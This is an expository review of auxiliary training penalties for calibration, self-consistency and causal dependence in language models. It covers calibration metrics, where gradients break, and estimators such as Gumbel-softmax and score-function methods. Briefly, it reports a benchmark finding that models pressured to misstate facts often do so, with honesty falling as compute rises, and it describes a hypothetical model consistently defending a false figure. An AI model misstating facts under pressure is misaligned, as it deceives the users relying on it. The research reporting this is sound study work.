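# Calibration, Contradiction and Causal Penalties in Language Model Training: What Can Be Differentiated and What the Evidence Shows

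## Losses, gradients and the properties the penalties target

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train the network by changing the parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The usual losses reward likely text or correct answers. They have no separate term for whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether its answers contradict each other, or whether an answer depends on the facts that should determine it. Many proposals for more truthful models add such terms, called auxiliary losses or penalties, each with a weight that sets how much it counts.

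### Ordinary training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the sentence about the quick brown fox. After "The quick brown fox", training should raise the probability of "jumps". The loss on that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If "jumps" had a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens would pay 10.37 every time. Added up over a text, this is the cross-entropy loss:

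L_main = − Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then repeats with new text. This works when the loss changes smoothly with the parameters. Token probabilities change smoothly, so the method works on cross-entropy. Some of the penalties depend on things that change in jumps, such as the wording of a finished answer, and for those the trainer needs a substitute for the gradient.

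Pretraining applies cross-entropy to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller, higher-quality set of examples, typically questions with answers, and trainers can compute the loss on only the answer tokens.

In the form of reinforcement learning that matters most here, the model writes its own answer, a checker compares it with a key, and the model receives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training raises the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what developers do after pretraining, lists this as the newest of three stages, after supervised fine-tuning and tuning to human preferences.

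Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same score as an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing has the higher average score whenever it has any chance of being right.

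### The weighted sum

In its general form, the proposal is:

L = L_main + λ₁ L_calibration + λ₂ L_contradiction + λ₃ L_causal

L_main is whichever ordinary objective the developer uses. A reward enters with a minus sign, because training lowers a loss and raises a reward. The developer picks the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and setting them all to zero gives ordinary training. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each term adds its own gradient, multiplied by its weight, to the total. A term whose gradient is zero therefore has no effect, however large its weight.

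L_main is needed because the penalties have trivial solutions. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never contradicts itself, and as Kalai and colleagues count errors, it makes none either. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write a consistency term in this weighted form and keep the main objective to rule out such solutions.

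Published losses of this form tend to include only some of the terms in the full sum. *The Confidence Paradox* (2025) combines cross-entropy with a penalty on the confidence of wrong answers. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration term to preference training. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) comes closer to the full sum by weighting consistency and calibration separately when training a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked positions in a text.

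Each penalty needs information that the model's own output does not contain.

L_calibration measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so computing it requires the correct answers. For instance, the calibration term in *Unsure but Certain* pushes confidence down in proportion to how little probability the model gives to the correct token.

L_contradiction measures how far the model commits to statements that cannot all be true. Someone has to specify which statements conflict. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* uses collected examples of what a dialogue model should not output. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use an external set of facts and rules. Pres and colleagues argue that a trainer can often score consistency without knowing the right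 answer. For example, if two prompts differ only in the opinion the user expresses, the answers should agree. The trainer still needs to know that the two prompts contain the same question.

L_causal measures whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. If a model suggests a diagnosis from a medical record, changing a decisive blood value should change the suggestion, but changing the hospital's name should not. The outside information is a set of known interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the input, each paired with its correct effect on the answer.

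Ordinary text is a poor source of causal knowledge, however much of it there is. Cross-entropy fits P(Y | X), the frequency of Y in cases where X was present. The causal quantity is P(Y | do(X)), the frequency of Y when someone sets X. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes hallucination partly to this difference. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand does not cause rain. A table of readings and weather would look the same if the needle did cause rain, so fitting the table more closely cannot show whether it does.

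### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level r that it uses, a fraction r of the answers at that level are right. Of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Real data rarely contain enough answers at any exact level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

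Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the two quantities between the bars are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Discrimination is a separate property: how consistently the model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

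The Brier score is the average of (q − a)² over all answers, where q is the confidence in an answer and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

In a set of ten example answers, the model gives five 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60%, and two are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. For the AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has more confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has more in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

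Six of the ten answers are right. If we replace the model's confidence in each answer with 60%, all ten fall into one bin whose accuracy and confidence are both 60%.

| Confidence on the two groups of five | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the model's own) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 80% and 40% (each group's true accuracy) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

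The constant has a perfect ECE, better than that of the model's own confidence, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) note in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a constant equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition. Its calibration also depends on the mix of questions. The constant is 20 points too low on the first five answers alone and 20 points too high on the other five. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a good calibration error on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on its subsets.

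*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports stated confidence close to the constant in models from the Qwen2.5 family, tested on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, the paper compares stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But it clustered near the 28% base rate and separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well, as measured by resolution, which is how far accuracy in the bins spreads around the overall accuracy. Agreement had the lower (better) Brier score, which reflects both calibration and resolution, at 0.147 against 0.171.

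The Brier score resists the constant because it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and only the first part of the right-hand side depends on q. It vanishes at q = p. A seemingly harmless variant, the plain distance |q − a|, lacks the property. With a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who honestly states 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, and one who claims certainty has 0.30. A penalty of that form would teach overconfidence.

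The logarithmic score, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, and cross-entropy is its counterpart for tokens. So pretraining already pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities, though these are probabilities of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting the text this way produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

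### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and honesty

Proposals often treat these four properties as one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, evaluates honesty by whether confidence matches ability, which is closer to calibration. The differences matter because each property needs different training data.

Accuracy means that the model's answers match the facts. Consistency means its outputs on related questions fit together. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty most clearly, calling a statement honest if it matches the model's belief. "Belief" here is shorthand for the answer the model gives steadily to neutral questions. A statement can therefore be honest but inaccurate if the belief is false.

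A model could get most facts right under plain questioning and still attach 100% confidence to every answer, accept some claims along with their negations, and abandon the facts when a prompt gives it a reason to. Parts of this have been observed. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy on a set of multi-step questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its ECE afterwards was 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, which is what near-total confidence in every answer would produce. Ren and colleagues put 30 models under pressure to misstate facts. Across a set of 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but accuracy and honesty clearly can move in opposite directions.

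A model can be calibrated without being consistent or expressing its uncertainty. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and assigns an internal probability of 0.3 to each answer. When a user rewords a question, the model gives a different answer, also with probability 0.3. It states both answers without any sign of doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) focuses on this last fault, that the calibrated probability is in a distribution the user never sees.

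A calibrated model can also be incoherent, because calibration averages over many cases, while logical consistency must hold in each one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. They tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 such pairs, taking the probability of "yes" from its first output token. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.29 on average, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. Jev, a model that its developer trained specifically for calibrated decisions, had a much smaller average difference of 0.064, but that was still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

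A model can be consistent without being truthful. If instructed to defend a false sales figure, it may repeat the figure however the question is worded, derive matching totals from it and claim full certainty, yet give the true figure when asked a neutral question outside that role. Confidence scores can also be consistent without being informative. Matta and colleagues found that scores stuck near 100% pass many logical checks simply because 1 × 1 = 1.

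A model can be honest without being accurate, calibrated or consistent. Suppose a model answers with 95% confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia, whether or not it is under pressure. Asked separately where the country's parliament sits, it answers just as steadily that it sits in the capital, Canberra. The model is wrong, overconfident and inconsistent, but each statement matches what it answers under neutral questioning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes such errors as incompetence, and adds that honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. An answer key does not help with this, because honest mistakes and lies are both marked wrong.

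## Where the gradient stops and how it can be restored

Training programs compute gradients by backpropagation. They record each operation that leads from the parameters to the loss, then work backward through the record, multiplying the rates at which each operation's output changes with its input. If one operation has a rate of zero, everything before it on that path receives a gradient of zero. Rounding is such an operation because a small change in its input usually leaves its output the same. For example, 2.30 and 2.31 both round to 2. Most of the proposed penalties contain at least one such operation.

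### Bins, counts and the top answer

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) point out in *Meta-Calibration* that the average confidence in ECE is differentiable, but bin membership and accuracy are not. An answer with confidence 0.64 stays in the 0.6 to 0.7 bin until its confidence crosses an edge, and the number of right answers in a bin is a whole number.

ECE still has a gradient between its jumps. As long as every answer stays in its bin and no top answer changes, the derivative of ECE with respect to one answer's confidence is +1/n in an overconfident bin and −1/n in an underconfident one, where n is the total number of answers. In the earlier set of ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, both bins were overconfident, so the derivative is 0.1 for all ten. Gradient descent then lowers every confidence at the same rate, whether the answer is right or wrong. This can close the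 gap between confidence and accuracy, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within a bin.

The gradient also does not reflect the jumps, which can be large. For example, if bin edges are at every tenth and there are two answers, a right one at 0.700 and a wrong one at 0.750, they fall into different bins, and the ECE is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.75, or 0.525. If the right answer's confidence rises to 0.701, the two share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5 and an average confidence of about 0.73. The ECE then drops to 0.23, but the gradient at 0.700 gives no indication of this.

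Argmax selects the answer with the highest score, and accuracy depends on that selection. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) formally defines ECE with the argmax as the predicted label and that label's probability as the confidence. When another answer overtakes the top one, their probabilities are equal at the crossover, so the confidence changes continuously, but the label switches abruptly and may go from wrong to right. Everywhere else the label is constant. Descent on ECE can therefore move confidence towards accuracy, but the gradient gives no direction for improving accuracy.

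The lack of a gradient through correctness doesn't matter if the answer is already settled. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that when predictions cannot change, correctness is a constant and only the binning needs a differentiable substitute. A language model that has finished its answer and is about to state a confidence is in a similar position.

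### Sampled text

A language model's token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities are differentiable with respect to the logits. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The result is a discrete index, such as token 4,817, and backpropagation can't pass through it. Backpropagation therefore can't reach the logits from anything measured on the sampled text, such as a stated confidence, a match with the answer key, or a contradiction between two replies.

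The average result over many draws is smooth, however. Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and now has to state a confidence of 0, 0.5 or 1, to which it gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Because the answer is wrong, the Brier losses of the three statements are 0, 0.25 and 1. The expected loss is

L = 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.8375

and it changes smoothly as the probabilities change, although each single draw costs exactly 0, 0.25 or 1. The methods for getting past the sampling step all try to obtain the gradient of such an average, or something close to it.

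### Outside verdicts and fixed labels

A fact-checker adds a second break in the gradient, after sampling. It may be a person, a database query or a program that returns 0 or 1, and none of these has a derivative that the training program can use. A neural network judge does have derivatives, but it reads tokens that have already been sampled, so the gradient still stops at the sampling step.

A term computed from the training data alone has no gradient to restore. Suppose a developer scores each reference answer in a dataset for contradictions and adds the scores to the loss. The scores do not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradients of the term and of its average are both zero, and no estimator can change that. The reported loss may still vary between batches because the examples differ, which can make the term look active. To affect training, the score must multiply something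 that depends on the model. For example, the developer could multiply each example's cross-entropy by a weight that falls as its contradiction score rises, so that the model learns less from contradictory examples. The developer could also compute the penalty from the model's own probabilities, as the semantic loss does for logical rules.

*MKO* (Margan, 2025), a short forum proposal, contains several of these cases in a few lines of code. It describes "Moral Kernel Optimization" as an addition to supervised fine-tuning, meant to make a model truthful and free of coercion. The loss function samples a reply from the logits and passes it to outside checks. If the reply fails a check called closure and its harm score is above 0.001, the function returns infinity. Otherwise it returns the cross-entropy, plus a weighted coercion score, minus a weighted truth score.

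The cross-entropy is computed from the logits and the reference labels, so it has its usual gradient. The coercion and truth scores are computed from the sampled reply, so as written they contribute no gradient, and a perfect truth check wouldn't change this. When a reply is rejected, the function returns early with infinity, a constant that also contributes no gradient, and that example's cross-entropy is lost. The result is ordinary fine-tuning that skips the examples on which the model's own reply was rejected.

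Margan reports that in what the post calls pilot simulations on 1,000 adversarial prompts, a truth measure rose from 0.61 to 0.87 and coercion fell from 0.34 to zero. The added scores cannot have caused these changes through their gradients. But the proposal also rejects and resamples replies when the model is in use, which changes the output without any training. To train on the scores, a developer could treat them as a reward and use the score-function estimator derived below. The penalty would need to be large but finite, because an infinite one would make the update infinite.

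### Smooth surrogates

The most direct repair is to replace the discontinuous operation with a smooth one. For ECE, each answer can belong partly to several bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives a soft-binned version in which a temperature sets how gradual the membership is, and hard bins return as the temperature approaches zero. For accuracy, Bohdal and colleagues use the rank of the correct answer, which is one plus the number of answers with higher logits. They replace each comparison of two logits with a smooth S-shaped curve and estimate accuracy as 2 minus the rank, or zero if that is negative. A correct answer in first place then counts as 1, one in second place as 0, and a near tie for first as something in between.

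The surrogate introduces bias because gradient descent minimises it instead of the original objective, and their minima may be in different places. Lowering the temperature brings the surrogate closer to the original objective, but it also concentrates the gradient near the edges and leaves little elsewhere.

Some surrogates have the same optimum as the quantity they replace. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to grade texts with a number. The usual measure of success is the correlation between the models' grades and reference grades, but correlation is defined only over a set of grades, so it cannot be used to reward a single grade. The paper proves that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation, and squared error can be computed for each grade. ECE has the same problem as correlation because it compares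 averages over a set. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, avoids this problem because it can be computed for each answer.

### Exact sums over a few tokens

If the output is one of a few tokens, the program can compute the average over all of them and needs no draw. One pass through the model gives all the probabilities. Write qᵢ for the probability of confidence token i and lᵢ for the loss if the model states it. With softmax probabilities, the derivative of L with respect to the logit of token i is

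qᵢ (lᵢ − L)

In the example, this gives 0.05 × (0 − 0.8375) = −0.042 for the token 0, −0.088 for 0.5 and +0.130 for 1. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the first two logits and lowers the third. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.057, 0.178 and 0.765, and the expected loss falls from 0.8375 to 0.809.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this expected Brier loss over the tokens from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues instead average the ten digit tokens into one predicted grade and then take the squared error. In the three-token example, the average confidence is 0.875 and its square is 0.766, which is less than the expected loss of 0.8375 by the variance of the confidence. Taking the squared error of the average suits a system that reports the average, but it penalizes too little when a model outputs one sampled value. If an answer has an even chance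 of being right, a model that outputs 0 half the time and 1 the other half would score as well as one that always outputs 0.5.

Exact sums are infeasible for longer text. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) notes that the exact gradient requires one evaluation of the loss per possible outcome, which is impractical when the loss is itself a neural network. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token answers.

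### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through

Another approach keeps the sampling but moves the randomness out of the way. The program adds a random number to each logit, drawn from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. The result has exactly the softmax probabilities. The noise does not depend on the parameters, so the only remaining obstacle is picking the highest, and a softmax can approximate that:

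yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit, gᵢ the noise and τ the temperature. The output is a blend of tokens, such as 70% "Paris" and 30% "Lyon", and the next layer receives the same mixture of their internal representations. Gradients pass through the blend. As τ approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token, and as τ grows, it becomes an even mixture of the whole vocabulary.

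Token blends are a problem for a judge trained only on real text. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as querying the reward model outside its training distribution. The straight-through estimator avoids the problem by computing the loss with the single drawn token and the gradient with a smooth function in its place. That function is the softmax of the logits in the plain version and the noisy blend in the straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

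The gradient then belongs to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the loss. In the three-token example, if the program writes the loss as the square of the stated confidence and applies the plain straight-through estimator at τ = 1, the average gradients are −0.077, −0.098 and +0.175, while the true ones are −0.042, −0.088 and +0.130. The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes, because they are the exact gradients of a more lenient loss, the square of the average confidence. With more samples, the estimate gets closer to these values rather than the true ones. *VGAS* (2026) makes this point about a refinement that averages over many noise draws per token, which removes the variance of the draws but not the bias.

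Reducing the bias tends to increase the variance, the scatter of individual estimates around their average. Wang and Bui report that lowering the temperature does this in the Gumbel-softmax version. They also examine ReinMax, an estimator that corrects part of the straight-through bias. In a small autoencoder with discrete internal codes, ReinMax gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for plain straight-through.

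*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used the method to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier built on the same model supplied the reward. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached an average reward of 0.763 on held-out reviews, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, the basic form of the score-function estimator. Its gradients had a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. Blends without the straight-through step reached only 0.590, and their gradients sometimes exploded.

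The gain required about two hours of training instead of one, and more memory, even though the program kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position. The classifier also had to share the model's vocabulary, which rules out using a search engine, a human reader or most existing judges in its place. The result is modest evidence. Nel measured success with the same classifier that supplied the gradients, and the trained model moved much farther from its starting point than the REINFORCE model did, so the higher reward may not mean better reviews. The temperature also stayed above 1.8 throughout the 250 training steps, far from the range in which blends resemble single tokens.

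### The score-function estimator

For a fact-checker with no derivatives, the usual tool is the score-function estimator. Several groups derived it independently in the 1960s, one of them for the design of nuclear reactors, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and f(y) the penalty for that output. Only p depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the expected penalty is

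∇ Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ f(y) ∇p(y)

where the sums run over all possible outputs. In this form sampling is no help, because the right-hand side is not an average over the model's outputs. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), so p(y) ∇log p(y) can replace ∇p(y):

∇ Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ p(y) f(y) ∇log p(y)

This is an average over the model's own outputs. To estimate it, the program samples some outputs, multiplies each one's penalty by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. It never differentiates the penalty function f, so f can be any procedure that returns a number. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each sampled text contributes the same update as fine-tuning on it would, scaled by the penalty and reversed in sign.

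In the three-token example, a draw of token i contributes lᵢ times a vector that has 1 − qᵢ for the drawn token and −qⱼ for each of the others:

| Confidence drawn | Share of draws | Loss | Gradient for the logits of 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.25 | −0.0125, +0.2125, −0.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 1 | −0.05, −0.15, +0.2 |
| Average over all draws | | 0.8375 | −0.042, −0.088, +0.130 |

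The average matches the exact gradient, so the estimator is unbiased, but single draws can be badly misleading. A draw of 0, the best possible statement, changes nothing, and a draw of 0.5 makes 0.5 less likely even though it is better than average.

The standard remedy is a baseline, a constant b that the program subtracts from every penalty. This does not change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log p(y) is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always one. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that a properly chosen baseline can reduce the variance substantially. In the example, the variance summed over the three logits is 0.038 without a baseline. It falls to 0.007 with the best value, b = 0.31. With b = 0.8375, the expected loss and a natural guess, it rises to 0.101 because the rare draws of 0 and 0.5 then produce very large updates.

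Some methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a second network to predict the baseline, which adds a good deal of computation. Sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them requires less computation. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other outputs from each output's reward.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward provides no information about confidence values the model never sampled. If the model in the example states its confidence eight times, the chance that it never says 0 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that it says 1 every time is 17%, and then all eight rewards are equal, so subtracting their average leaves no update. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found even more skewed confidence in three open-weight models. Sampled ten times per question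 on mathematical problems, the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their wrong answers also clustered at high confidence values. Training one of the models with RLCR, which subtracts the Brier loss from the reward, did not remove the pattern.

They also prove that if one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute logit gradients of the expected Brier reward sum to at most 2ε. This bound applies to the exact gradient as well, since qᵢ is a factor in the formula. An exact sum removes the noise and includes every confidence value at every step, but a value that the model almost never uses still gets only a small gradient.

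Longer outputs and more penalties increase the variance. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that the variance can grow with the square of the number of terms in the penalty. This is because the whole penalty multiplies the gradient of every sampled token, including tokens that had no influence on most of the terms. A single reward that adds up scores for calibration, consistency and causal dependence therefore gives a noisier gradient estimate than any of those scores would alone.

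The same derivation applies to penalties on several outputs at once. Pres and colleagues write consistency as the expected score of a set of sampled answers, for example 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they conflict. The joint log-probability of two independent answers is the sum of their log-probabilities, so without a baseline, penalizing a conflict makes the right answer less likely as much as the wrong one. A causal penalty that compares sampled answers before and after an edit to the prompt has the same structure.

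The derivation assumes that f does not depend on the parameters. This holds for a fact-checker but fails when the reward uses the model's own probabilities, as the predicted grade in *REAL* does. The gradient then has two terms:

∇ E[r] = E[ r ∇log p(c) + ∇r ]

where E is the average over sampled reasoning texts c, and r is the reward. The first term is the score-function estimator and trains the reasoning. The second is ordinary backpropagation and trains the grade that follows it. A program that leaves out the second term follows the wrong gradient. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Zhang and colleagues gained 8.4 points of Pearson correlation (out of 100) over supervised fine-tuning. Training with a right-or-wrong reward from the same kind of starting point gave worse correlations. That comparison changes the reward along with the estimator, so it does not show how much the second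 term contributed.

### Filtering and fine-tuning

A developer can also avoid the estimator by sampling many outputs, keeping those that pass the check, and fine-tuning on them with cross-entropy. Pres and colleagues mention earlier work that did this with the mutually consistent part of a model's outputs. The first step of this training is, on average, a gradient step on the log probability that an output passes.

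The logarithm makes the gradient much larger for rare outputs. If the developer in the three-token example keeps only statements of 0, the fine-tuning gradient on that token's logit is −0.95, more than twenty times the −0.042 of the expected Brier loss. But on average only one draw in twenty passes the filter, so most of the sampling is wasted, and if none passes there is nothing to train on. The filter also discards the size of the penalty, since 0.5 and 1 both count as failures even though the penalty for 1 is four times as large. And if the fine-tuning covers all of the kept text, the model learns the wrong answer along with the suitably low confidence.

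| Signal | Differentiable part | Usual repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on answer probabilities | Average confidence within each bin | Soft bins and soft ranks | Bias that depends on the temperature |
| Whether the top answer is right | None | Cross-entropy or a soft rank | The surrogate can improve while accuracy does not |
| Confidence stated as one of a few tokens | Expected loss over those tokens | Exact sum | Works only for short lists; rare values still get small gradients |
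| Sampled text read by a neural judge | The judge and the token probabilities, but not the draw between them | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Bias, memory and a shared vocabulary |
| Sampled text scored by a person, program or database | Log-probability of the sampled text | Score-function estimator | High variance, so many samples |
| The same, with a pass-or-fail check | Log-probability of the kept text | Filtering and fine-tuning | Discarded samples and a changed objective |
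| Score of fixed training labels | None | None; the score can weight the examples instead | The term has no effect as it stands |

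## Calibration penalties on the model's answer probabilities

Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, ordinary training already rewards calibration. A penalty on answer probabilities can only help where a model is still miscalibrated, so we first need to establish where this happens.

### Pretrained models

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect pretraining to calibrate whole answers as well as single tokens. To measure confidence, they sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer), and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They call the model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right.

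Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group holds 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every answer in that group by 6/7, and of every other answer by 4/3. Its cross-entropy per question would fall by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

and it would not need to know anything new about the right answers. Training that minimises cross-entropy should not leave such an easy reduction unused.

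The argument is only partly proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. They assume, with some support from earlier theory, that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn. Whether the reweighting is easy to learn depends on the question. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to adjust its probabilities starting with the first token, so it must estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris" before it has written anything. They prove that a model with such estimates could do the reweighting with a small added circuit, but not that training would find the circuit.

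This gives testable predictions. Pretrained ("base") models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Calibration may fail after training with a loss that is not a proper score, such as preference training or rewards for correctness. It may also fail when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because then it often cannot predict its own final answer.

In more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two trivia datasets, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those below one billion parameters. Many models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the supervised fine-tuned version, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version that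 was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Written reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on networks to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be poor where these predictions were poor. The argument requires this correlation, though the evidence for it here comes from one model family on one dataset.

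So a base model that answers directly has little need for a calibration penalty. But few people use base models, and later training seems to damage their calibration.

### Penalties from image classification

Researchers developed most calibration penalties for image classifiers, which are often badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from base language models to training practice. Language model developers stop before the loss on unseen data rises, while classifier developers often continue as long as accuracy improves. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) show in *ESD* that with longer training, ECE approaches zero on the training images but rises on the test images. A penalty computed on the same training images then has almost nothing to correct. One remedy is to reserve part of the training set, 10% in their experiments, for the penalty alone.

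Hard-binned ECE gives only a partial gradient, so each penalty below replaces the bins with something smoother. qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) in 2018. It compares answers in pairs:

MMCE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − qᵢ)(aⱼ − qⱼ) k(qᵢ, qⱼ)

The kernel k is 1 when two confidences are equal and falls smoothly towards zero as they move apart. If a model gives five answers at 80% confidence and four are right, the errors are +0.2 four times and −0.8 once. They sum to zero, so the penalty is zero. If only three are right, the errors sum to −1 and the penalty is positive. The developer has to choose how fast the kernel falls, and Yoon and colleagues found the results sensitive to that choice.

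Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, use soft bins of the kind described earlier. The share of an answer with confidence q that goes to bin m is

uₘ(q) = exp(−(q − ξₘ)²/T) / Σₗ exp(−(q − ξₗ)²/T)

where ξₘ is the centre of the bin and T a temperature. The size, accuracy and average confidence of each bin become weighted sums, and the usual ECE formula applies to them. With bin edges at every tenth, an answer at 0.700 belongs equally to the bins on either side. At 0.701 the upper bin's share is 2% larger than the lower one's if T is 0.01, and seven times as large if T is 0.0001. The lower temperature therefore brings back most of the jump.

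Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, drop the comparison with accuracy. Their MDCA loss compares how much confidence each class receives with how often it occurs:

L_MDCA = (1/K) Σⱼ | average confidence in class j − frequency of class j |

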